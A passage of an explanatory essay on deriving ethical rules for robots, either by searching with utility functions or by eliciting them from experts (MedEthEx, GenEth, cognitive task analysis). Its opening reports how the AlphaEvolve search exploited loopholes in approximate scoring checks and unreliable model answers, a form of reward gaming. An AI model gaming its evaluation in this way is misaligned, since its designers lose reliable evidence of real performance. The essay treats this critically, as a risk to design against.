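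The clearest documented cases of a search exploiting its score come from proxies. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". Some conditions have to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive at every point, but a scoring program can check only a limited number of points. The search found loopholes in these approximate checks instead of genuine solutions. It also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that people have to design the evaluation carefully. They could recognise a false solution because they had an exact definition of a real one, but nobody has an exact definition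 of considerate behaviour in a corridor.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a similar problem with the same system. The search was meant to find a formula that ranks geometric shapes by their mathematical features, but the first few runs found formulas that relied on a count of the steps the calculation had already taken. A corridor simulator could leak information in the same way, for instance if people on the floor always appeared late in a run.

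Designers also have a practical reason to use proxies. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) found that program search tends to stall or exploit loopholes unless the score rises smoothly as candidates improve. In a problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders, which worked better than they would have expected counting the contacts to work. Designers can limit the risk by guiding the search with a smooth proxy and choosing among the finalists with the real utility function.

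Another precaution is to search less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several such proposals, though it notes that most exploits on record have been harmless. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which choose from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the best. If the corridor designers picked at random from the top four rules under the faulty function, the average true score would be −2.98 instead of −4.95. But the same four rules also score highest under the correct function, so designers who had made no mistake would get −2.98 on average instead of −0.10.

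### Whether search avoids moral intuition

One attraction of search is that it seems to replace people's feelings about right and wrong with calculation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral intuitions are unreliable.
2. Rules that people supply carry those intuitions with them.
3. A search selects rules by their computed consequences, without asking anyone whether a rule seems right.
4. So the rules that a search finds do not depend on moral intuition.

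There is some evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, cite experiments in which people's intuitions shifted with morally irrelevant features of the situation. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ markedly from those of ordinary people. People plausibly put their intuitions into the rules they supply, although long experience may have corrected some of those intuitions.

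The argument fails at the step from 3 to 4. Even if nobody has to judge the finished rules, somebody has to write the utility function first. In the corridor example, the designers have to decide whether frightening a patient counts as a harm if the patient doesn't fall. They also have to decide how bad it is to pass someone with a walking aid compared with stopping, and they set it at 50 times as bad. Finally, they have to decide whose welfare to include, and their formula gives no weight to the comfort of people walking unaided. The same choices go into any such formula, including the Societal Stability Score, which a study covered below uses to rank rules for simulated societies.

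*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* points out that a formula found by search has no meaning apart from the test cases, features, penalties, tie-breakers and stopping criteria. In a search for an ethical rule, some of these choices are moral ones, though they look like engineering. If the hospital's designers simulate only the day shift, patients who walk the corridor at night have no influence on the rule.

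Designers cannot settle these choices with facts alone. Kim and colleagues warn against the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. An example is inferring that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. They raise the same objection to letting machines learn ethics through simulated evolution, since a norm can evolve without being valid. Designers can ask people for the weights, but the answers measure what people prefer, which may include prejudice. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. Kim and colleagues argue that leaving race out of its scenarios was already an ethical choice, and that this choice left the other preferences unexamined.

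The essay *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* makes the strongest claim for calculation but also concedes the most. It describes HedonMed, an imagined care robot that looks for acts with good enough consequences for everyone's happiness, and claims that none of the robot's answers rests on expert judgment or any intuition. It later admits that HedonMed's initial values would come from experts and intuitions, and asks where else anyone could begin. It argues that the happiness these values lead to justifies them, whoever supplied them. But the essay states at the outset that it assumes happiness is the only good, and other people's intuitions go against that assumption. HedonMed must also avoid advice so inhumane that its users would switch it off, so their intuitions limit what it can advise.

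A weaker version of the argument still holds. With a search, people use intuition to set the weights instead of the rules, and a few weights may be easier to state, inspect and contest than many rules. Five yes-or-no features give 32 situations, and people who write the rules directly may have to judge each one. A formula with one weight for each feature and one for stopping needs only six numbers. A patients' group that thinks 50 points is too low can say so without going through every rule.

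The driving formulas show that visible weights are not enough, since their crash penalties were published but it still took a calculation to find how much reckless driving they would allow. An error in a weight can also affect more decisions than an error in a rule for one situation, because it can distort every comparison that the search makes. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a robot whose builders programmed Asimov's laws as large negative utilities, and warns that a small change in the code, even a typing error, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

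### Whether duties fit into a utility function

Another objection is that a formula cannot add up duties and rights. A nurse who has promised to stay with a patient may think she ought to keep the promise even if leaving would do slightly more good. Hibbard replies that a utility function can score whole histories, meaning everything the machine does and observes, not just the outcome. It can then subtract points for each broken rule according to its severity, even if everyone ends up better off. The U(r, s) of a rule search allows this too, since it covers everything that follows when the machine obeys the rule.

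Hibbard's general claim is that a utility function can express any complete and transitive ranking of histories. Complete means that any two histories compare as better, worse or equal. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For histories that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, a standard construction is

u(h) = the sum of 1/2^i over every history i that ranks below h.

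If g ranks above h, then h and every history below it are also below g. The sum for g is therefore larger, so the numbers are in the same order as the ranking.

This result only turns a finished ranking into numbers, and somebody still has to produce the ranking. Some people also deny that every pair of histories can be compared, for example when one person's pain must be weighed against another's pleasure. Hibbard answers that societies already make such comparisons when they divide money between schools and hospitals, and that if people do not tell a powerful machine their complete preferences, something else will decide for them.

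The numbers in this construction also preserve only the order, whereas a rule search takes averages, in which many small gains can offset one grave wrong. With a penalty of 10,000 points, driving past the person on the floor is worthwhile if it saves more than 10,000 stops. Some people hold that no saving of time could justify even a tiny risk of abandoning that person. They reject continuity, one of the four assumptions behind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on maximising average utility. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Hibbard correctly notes that an agent can still make decisions without continuity, but a search that averages a single finite number cannot represent such an agent's preferences.

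Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that adjusting utilities is not enough. They imagine a robot that cares for three hospital patients. One needs resuscitation now, but if the robot stays to help, its battery will run out before it can reach the charger, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Suppose it can save one life by staying, or an average of 1.5 lives by leaving to recharge. Raising the reward for each life saved does not help, because it raises both totals in proportion. Baum and colleagues say that at least some ethicists would want the robot to stay. They argue that even people who disagree should hesitate to build a robot that leaves, because anyone who saw it turn away from a dying patient would not trust it.

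Hibbard could reply that the formula should penalise the act of turning away. Baum and colleagues attach utilities to states of the world, but Hibbard's function scores histories, so it can distinguish abandoning a patient from being unable to reach one later. A large enough penalty would make the robot stay in this case. However, the penalty might still be too small if leaving could save enough other people, and Baum and colleagues want a guarantee in advance that some acts will not happen.

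### Constraints, separate scores and changed weights

A hard constraint is a condition that no gain in utility can outweigh. Designers can apply one during the search by discarding every rule that breaks it in any simulated case, then choosing the best of the rest. They can also apply it while the machine is running. Baum and colleagues propose a "deontic filter", which removes forbidden acts before the machine maximises utility among those that remain. In their example, the filter would require the robot to answer any high-priority request, whatever its battery level.

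Constraints can compensate for a faulty utility function. If the corridor designers still give walking aids a weight of zero but forbid the robot to drive past anyone using one, the search rejects "stop only for the floor" and returns "stop for aids or the floor". The designers don't have to decide how many stops are as bad as one stumble, but they do have to think of the harm, and if they have thought of it, they could also have included it in the utility function.

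Uncertainty makes constraints harder to apply. The filter that Baum and colleagues describe depends on how urgent a request is, but their robot is not told this, because patients might then exaggerate. A corridor robot whose camera is never completely certain has a similar problem. It must stop for everybody unless its designers accept some risk of passing someone on the floor, and accepting even a one-in-a-million risk is a trade-off. Constraints can also conflict and leave no permitted act, and Nallur doubts that any program could judge some principles, such as whether the harm done in war is proportionate to its aim. When designers can express a constraint precisely and check every possible case, they can be certain that the machine will not break it within their model. If they check only a sample, a search can exploit the cases they left out, as AlphaEvolve did.

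Designers can also avoid choosing weights before the search by reporting several scores separately. For the corridor, these could be the number of stops, of people with walking aids passed, and of people on the floor passed. Any rule that stops for unaided walkers is worse than an otherwise identical rule that doesn't, since it makes more stops without improving the other two scores. This eliminates four of the eight rules without any weights. "Never stop" remains because no other rule makes as few stops, so somebody still has to compare the four rules that are left.

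Separate scores also preserve information that is lost in a total. The HedonMed essay describes a robot that reminds patients to take medicine and rates each act for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. When the medicine has become urgent, a reminder rates 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 3. An act rated 0, 1 and 2 would also total 3, but it would respect the patient's wishes, which the reminder overrides.

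When designers do use weights, they can test whether the chosen rule remains the best one when the weights change. In the corridor, "stop for aids or the floor" remains the best rule as long as the penalty for passing someone with a walking aid is more than 1 point, the penalty for a stop. People who would set the penalty for passing at 5, 50 or 500 points can therefore agree on the rule. The choice of rule depends more on the weights if the robot cannot tell a person on the floor from someone walking without an aid. The robot must then stop for all 901 people without aids or for none of them, and stopping is better only if the penalty for passing the person on the floor is more than 901 points.

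The same test can reveal a disagreement that changes the decision. In Hibbard's example, a police robot sees a gunman aiming at a victim and has to decide whether to shoot the gunman. He gives the victim's survival four times the weight of the gunman's, and shooting scores 0.764 against 0.36 for holding fire. With his probabilities unchanged, shooting scores higher as long as the victim's weight is more than about 1.13 times the gunman's. If both lives count equally, holding fire scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.55. People who disagree about whether the victim should count twice or ten times as much don't need to settle the question, but those who think all lives count equally would have to reject the decision to shoot.

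A weight test covers only the harms on the designers' list. Raising the penalty for passing people with walking aids from 0 to 2 would change the corridor robot's rule, but the designers would try this only if somebody had told them that such people stumble.

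## How rules are obtained from experienced people

Elicitation starts from what experienced people know. A porter, for example, could have warned the corridor designers about the stumbles in one sentence. Elicitation methods differ mainly in how much they require a person to put into words. This matters because part of any skill is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully express.

### From stated rules to verdicts on cases

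The most direct method is to ask an experienced person for the rule. A designer asks a hospital porter what a robot should do when it meets a bed, the porter says "always stop", and a programmer can program that rule the same afternoon. To check the rule, the designer looks for cases where the porter wouldn't follow it, such as an empty bed parked against the wall. The designer then either adds each exception to the rule or concludes from it that the porter was following a different rule.

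A committee can also write the rules. Its members argue over drafts until they have a text they can all sign, as happened with New York State's guidelines for allocating scarce ventilators. The result is a public document, usually with reasons, which the members can check against outside comments and past cases. Members sometimes reach agreement by keeping the wording vague, and a programmer can do little with a rule such as "treat every patient with respect".

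Interviewers who use the critical decision method ask experienced people to describe an incident instead of stating a rule. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues developed the method in 1988 in a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer picks a real, non-routine event that called for expert judgment, then works through it with prepared questions about how the person decided. A porter might describe the day a patient collapsed beside the lift. The interviewer would ask what the porter noticed first, what else they considered doing, and what a new colleague would have missed. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor report that researchers have used the method with paramedics, tank platoon leaders, structural engineers and computer programmers, among others.

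The critical decision method belongs to a family of techniques called cognitive task analysis. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the work into eliciting knowledge, analysing it and presenting it in a form others can use. One such form is a table listing what made a task difficult, the common errors, and the cues and strategies the expert relied on. Cognitive task analysis uses an incident to find out how the person was thinking, whereas an older interview method, the critical incident technique, describes what the person did. Designers still have to turn the results of either method into a rule.

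These interviews are common in medicine. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 80 studies of clinicians' decisions from 13 countries. In a typical small study, *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, researchers asked ten specialists to describe a recent case that had been hard to diagnose or treat.

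Researchers can check such accounts by interviewing people with different experience about similar events. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition to Inform the Design of a Congenital Heart Disease Clinical Decision Support System* compares what heart specialists and emergency physicians know and do when treating the same kind of patient. Researchers can also ask about routine work, because a rule based only on dramatic incidents may not suit other situations. *Designing for implementation*, a study of how trauma staff in Alberta screen patients for partner violence, used the critical decision method for critical or unusual cases. For routine work, it used a second kind of interview that breaks a task into steps and records the knowledge each step requires.

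In the think-aloud method, the expert says whatever comes to mind while doing the task, so there is no delay between the event and the account. Researchers analyse the transcript and can check it by seeing whether each act fits what the expert had just said. The method suits slow work, such as planning a rota, better than fast work, such as dodging a bed. Brown and colleagues also argue that the analysis of such transcripts was not designed to show how the surroundings affect a decision.

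Experts have the least to put into words when they only judge cases. The designers describe a case and two possible acts, the expert says which act is right, and a program looks for a rule that fits all the answers. The designers can then test that rule on cases the program has not seen.

### A rule from four cases

The best-known work of this kind in machine ethics is by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. It long predates today's language models, but every step of its method is visible. Users of their first program, JEREMY, rated how pleasant each act would be for each person, from −2 to +2, and how likely that was. The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) moved away from this method because most ethicists believe that its underlying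 theory can permit violations of individual rights.

Anderson and colleagues drew on W. D. Ross, who held that people have several "prima facie" duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross thought people had to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program, which they called MedEthEx, to find the rule behind those intuitions.

MedEthEx handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, improving the patient's life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each act receives a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 for autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous,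 meaning that the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. Otherwise, accepting scores +1.

The program learned from four cases. The scores are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-standing religious reasons | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
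| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, believing he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the wrong act from those of the right one. The first case gives (−4, −4, +3). Swapping the acts gives (+4, +4, −3), which serves as an example that the rule must reject. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical conditions covering every correct example and no incorrect one. It found that one act is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds for the differences in their scores:

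- autonomy is at least +3;
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2;
- benefit is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give a case that was not among the four. A patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, but this time the likely complications are mild. Accepting the refusal scores −1, −1 and +2, and trying again scores +1, +1 and −1. The differences are −2, −2 and +3, so the first condition holds and the rule is to accept the refusal. They say medical ethicists would advise the same.

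Only 18 cases are possible, since harm and benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson report that the rule gave the right answer in the 14 that the program had not seen. This is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because the first condition alone settles the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous. The "right" answers also came from a discussion of similar cases in a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. Anderson and Anderson believed that bioethicists agreed on these answers, but they did not poll any. A person also has to answer the hardest question, whether a frightened or misinformed patient is deciding freely, before the program can start.

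Anderson and colleagues used logical conditions partly because fixed weights for the duties could not reproduce the verdicts. The first and third cases alone show this if all the weights are positive. In the third case, 2 points each of harm and benefit outweigh 2 points of autonomy. With fixed weights, 4 points each would then outweigh 4 points of autonomy, and so would also outweigh 3. But in the first case, 3 points of autonomy outweigh 4 points each of harm and benefit.

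The difficulty comes from the scale as much as from the weights. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.2 for harm, 0.8 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. A utility function can therefore reproduce these verdicts, but whoever sets the scale has to know them first.

### From advice to robots

MedEthEx only gave advice. EthEl, an elder-care system, uses the same rule to decide when to remind somebody to take medicine and when to report a refusal to a supervisor. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and the hours until that harm would occur, and the greatest benefit that could be lost and the hours until that loss. As the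 hours pass, the robot adjusts the scores of its possible acts until the rule selects a reminder.

EthEl replaces "trying again" with reporting to the supervisor. This assumes that a robot reporting on a resident is in the same moral position as a doctor who reopens a conversation. Some residents might think being reported is worse, and the rule is not based on any verdicts from them.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other kinds of dilemma. GenEth starts without a list of duties and builds one in dialogue with an ethicist. In their main example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should leave the driver in control. The ethicist names three relevant features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.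 On these features, in that order, the right act differs from the wrong one by (0, 0, +2), and swapping the two acts gives (0, 0, −2).

GenEth begins with a rule that sets a minimum of −2 for each difference, so it accepts everything. It then raises the minimums until the rule rejects the swapped version. Here, raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough.

In the second case, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The differences are (0, +2, −2), which the first rule wrongly rejects. GenEth starts again and produces a rule with two alternatives: lane-keeping is at least +1, or both lane-keeping and autonomy are at least −1. The new rule fits both cases and neither of their swapped versions. A third case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, adds two features (keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people) but leaves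 the rule unchanged. After six cases, the rule has five alternatives.

GenEth also reports a contradiction when the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores. The ethicist then has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. A porter who says "stop" for one bed and "go" for another that seems identical would have to explain the difference, and might mention for the first time that the second bed was empty.

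However, the method can't detect a gap between the cases. One of the rule's five alternatives requires only that lane-keeping be at least +1, and another only that preventing harm be at least +1. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take over and steer back. Taking over is preferable under the rule because it is better for lane-keeping, but so is leaving the driver in control, because that is better for preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine it. To fix this fault, someone would have to think of the swerve and add it as a seventh case.

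Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions to test GenEth's rules. The questions covered medication reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority never disagreed with it on any question. But about 60% of the questions used cases GenEth had learned from, so only about 11 were new. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

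Anderson and Anderson expected agreement to rise if they reworded the questions to make the ethical features clearer. It might, but the ethicists would then have less to work out for themselves. The test also measures only whether ethicists agree with a rule, and a rule they all like could still work badly in traffic.

The project continued for several more years. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz ran the approach on a simulated robot and a real one. A journal version, *GenEth* (2018), still held that ethicists should determine a machine's principles by consensus.

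### Who counts as an expert

Those principles came from ethicists, while the interview studies relied on practitioners, and the two groups qualify as experts in different ways. In the infectious-disease study, an expert needed board certification, at least five years of full-time clinical work, and recognition as an expert by peers. These all suggest that someone has seen many cases and learned how they usually turn out.

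Expertise in ethics is harder to certify. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, a short paper by a team studying how robots should treat people, defines an ethics expert as a philosophy professor who teaches the subject, but describes this as an imperfect substitute. A professor knows the arguments and can notice when two verdicts conflict, but may never have watched a robot interact with a patient.

The team also surveyed ordinary adults. Both groups judged a robot's behaviour in two scenarios, playing a board game with a child and teaching an older adult to sort pills. The main question was how far the robot may deceive people to motivate them for their own good. The team warns against treating the public's answers as proof, since most drivers may exceed the speed limit and that does not make it right. It proposes looking first for acts that both groups approve of. Where the groups disagree and little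 is at stake, the team suggests the robot could do something at least some people find reasonable. Anderson and Anderson are stricter and would keep machines out of any activity on which ethicists have not reached a consensus.

The public has a claim to be heard even if it isn't right more often, because patients have to share the corridor with the robot and know best whether it frightens them. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* adds that people sometimes want treatment that falls short of strict ethical norms, such as comfort instead of honesty.

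Designers can avoid ranking porters, patients and ethicists by asking each group different questions. Porters can say how often people stumble when something passes close by, and patients can say how much they mind being startled. An ethicist can ask whether the hospital would accept the same reasoning if the delayed person were a surgeon. Problems arise when one group answers for another, such as when an ethicist estimates how often people fall.

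### Constitutions and grading criteria

Recent work often elicits values rather than finished rules. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) collected concerns about robots in health care, education and private homes from published research, then had two focus groups of technology ethicists check the resulting list of topics and values. The list went into a web tool that can remind designers to consider privacy, for example, but they still have to decide what the robot should do at a bedroom door.

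Companies that develop language models write the guidance out, sometimes as a constitution, which is a list of rules or principles to guide the model's behaviour. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Staff write most of the text, and both companies have sought outside comments. Anthropic's constitution sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise explains values that the model should weigh. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, so that a user cannot override the company's firmest rules.

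The method behind these documents is closer to that of committee guidelines than to GenEth's. The writers state principles in prose, which the model has to interpret, whereas GenEth's conditions need no interpretation once somebody has supplied the scores. Prose can cover far more situations, but it makes the machine's behavior harder to predict.

Specialists also write grading criteria for particular tasks. For HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in specific conversations and assigned each criterion points to add or deduct. A criterion might reward telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria. The physicians in effect supply a utility function one conversation at a time. This suits people who can recognise a good answer but could not state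 a general rule. If a developer trains a model to raise such a score, the training does not account for any harm the physicians left out, just as in a rule search.

### What elicitation does well

Asking experienced people works even where nobody can build a simulator. To find a rule about refused treatment by simulated trial, designers would have to simulate how patients react to a second conversation, how many change their minds, and how many later regret it. MedEthEx instead needed four cases and a verdict on each to obtain its rule.

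Interviewing experienced people also uncovers rare, serious events quickly. A porter who has once found somebody on the corridor floor is likely to mention it in the first interview, whereas a simulation may need thousands of cases to include one such event. The critical decision method makes this even more likely, because the interviewer asks about non-routine events. The porter does not have to know how rare such a fall is. If the remedy takes as little effort as stopping to raise the alarm, designers can adopt it as a rule after a single report.

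Experienced people can also use concepts that nobody knows how to score. A nurse can often tell whether a patient is refusing treatment out of conviction or fear. A simulator would need to model both motives, and a utility function would need a measurable sign of the difference, which a search could exploit. The rule "try again if the patient seems frightened" avoids these requirements when a person applies it, but a machine applying it alone would still need some way to recognise fear.

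Finally, when a rule comes from experienced people, someone can explain and defend the judgments behind it. In GenEth, each alternative in a rule can be traced to the cases that produced it, and Anderson and Anderson propose using those cases and their origin to justify what a machine does. If a resident's family objects to the robot reporting a missed dose, the care home can look up the case behind that decision and ask the ethicist who judged it to defend the verdict or change it. The designers of a rule found by simulated trial can defend their weights and their simulator, but none of them judged that the robot should report this kind of refusal.

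## What experienced people cannot reliably tell

A porter's rule "always stop for beds" is worth installing in a robot only if four claims are true:

1. Long experience has given the porter a good rule.
2. The porter knows which rule it is.
3. The porter can state it completely.
4. A rule that suits a porter also suits a robot.

The second and third claims matter less if the designers ask people for verdicts on cases instead of stated rules, but the first and fourth matter whatever they ask people for.

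### When experience teaches

Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, spent much of his career studying experts who decide well, such as fire commanders. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein hold that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The work must offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Confidence is not a substitute, because people also feel sure of intuitions that have no skill behind them.

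Fire commanders meet both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it did. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on decision-making, points out that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. Nurses and physicians were on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Designers therefore have to ask whether a nurse has had the chance to learn the particular task, rather than rely on the job title.

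Larrick and Feiler stress in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the feedback also has to be accurate. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and his hunches kept coming true.

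A porter who always stops for beds has a milder version of this problem. He cannot learn that many of his stops were unnecessary because he never sees what happens when somebody keeps walking, whereas a simulator can test both stopping and walking on.

Most moral decisions combine a prediction with a value judgment, and the two conditions apply only to the prediction. A porter who passes too close to a woman on crutches sees within seconds whether she stumbles, but he gets no such feedback on whether sparing her a fright is worth delaying a blood delivery. His experience is therefore good evidence about whether someone will stumble, but much weaker evidence about how to weigh a stumble against a delay. For some decisions, people can't check even the prediction. A doctor who gives the last ventilator to one patient never learns how the other would have done with it.

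People mostly get feedback on questions of value from other people, who may teach them anything. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) describes an experiment in which 130 online participants repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as a die with people drawn inside its spots. Both dice always held the same number of people, so neither choice saved more lives. For some participants, the screen called the die with fewer spots "correct", and for others the die with more spots. After 30 rounds, both sets had learned their rule, and they kept to it for another 20 rounds without feedback. In a second experiment, when the rule conflicted with saving more people, participants preferred to save more people.

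Participants may just have been playing along with a strange game. Still, a hospital could teach its porters a pointless rule in much the same way, by scolding anyone who breaks it. The drawbacks of such a rule would be harder to notice than a difference in the number of people on a screen.

### What experts leave out

Even people with a good rule may not know what it is. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they did it, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital later confirmed the findings.

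The nurses' skill is an example of tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Small children, for example, can tell a dog from a cat but can't explain how. Other skills start as explicit instructions and become tacit with practice. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) reports that people perform a practised skill faster and largely without conscious awareness, so experts lose access to the steps and decisions they once learned one by one.

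Sullivan and colleagues measured how much three colorectal surgeons left out when teaching colonoscopy. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Each surgeon taught a junior doctor on video, under instructions to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons in detail about the videos and used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and the critical decisions, such as judging how hard one can push without causing harm. Finally, they checked how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

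| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even the most thorough surgeon left out more than half of the decisions when teaching, and a programmer needs those decisions to write a decision rule. The percentages are rough, because the lists came from the same three surgeons and a single interviewer. The true omissions may be larger, since anything all three also forgot in the interviews is missing from the lists. The count may also overstate some omissions, because it included a surgeon's failure to mention a colleague's habit that he might not share.

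*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), another study at the same university, used a more independent list. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening through the neck into the airway, and the researchers interviewed three other surgeons to help build the list. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, although the list contained only five decisions. In later interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps without prompting and 31 with it, so about a third of the procedure was still missing.

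For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview produced a much fuller account, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so the difference may be partly due to the surgeon rather than the interview.

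Designers can recover more of the decisions by asking several people. If each expert independently left out 70% of the decisions, three experts would together miss 0.7³, or about 34%, and five would miss about 17%. Real experts will probably miss more, because practice tends to make the same steps automatic for everyone.

All three studies concern manual work, and a nurse may find it easier to say who should get priority than to describe how an instrument feels. But the colonoscopy list also includes deciding whether the patient is tolerating the procedure, a judgement close to what a rule for considerate behaviour has to capture. A junior doctor can fill the gaps in an explanation by watching and asking questions, but a robot running a stated rule has only what the programmer entered. Stated rules can also be plainly wrong, as some experts' rules for diagnosing soybean diseases were in a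 comparison covered below.

Collecting verdicts avoids much of this trouble, and the resulting rule can outperform the person who gave them. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted their judgments from 11 test scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people judge similar cases inconsistently and a formula doesn't. The formula removes only errors that vary from one judgment to the next. If a clinician always gives one scale too much weight, the formula will too.

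### Rules made for people

Even a good rule that a porter states completely may reflect the limits of porters. "Always stop for beds" is easy to remember at the end of a night shift, but a robot could just as easily store a rule with forty exceptions. A porter who walks at 1.5 metres per second and needs a second to react covers 1.5 metres before he starts to stop. At the same speed, a robot that reacts in a tenth of a second covers 15 centimetres, so it could safely pass closer to a corner if its brakes are good.

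Other rules guard against temptation. A hospital may forbid staff to open the records of patients not in their care, even when a quick look might help, because curious people can easily find excuses to look. A robot has no curiosity, but the company that runs it may have its own reasons for wanting the data. Other rules exist because of working conditions. If porters always move heavy patients in pairs to protect their backs, a robot with a strong lifting arm may not need a partner.

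Kahneman and Klein note that machines outperform people in very predictable work partly because people's attention occasionally lapses. Many hospital precautions, such as reading an order back aloud, exist to catch such lapses. A robot that copies these precautions may waste time and still have no protection against its own typical failures, such as sunlight blinding its camera, which no porter has a rule for.

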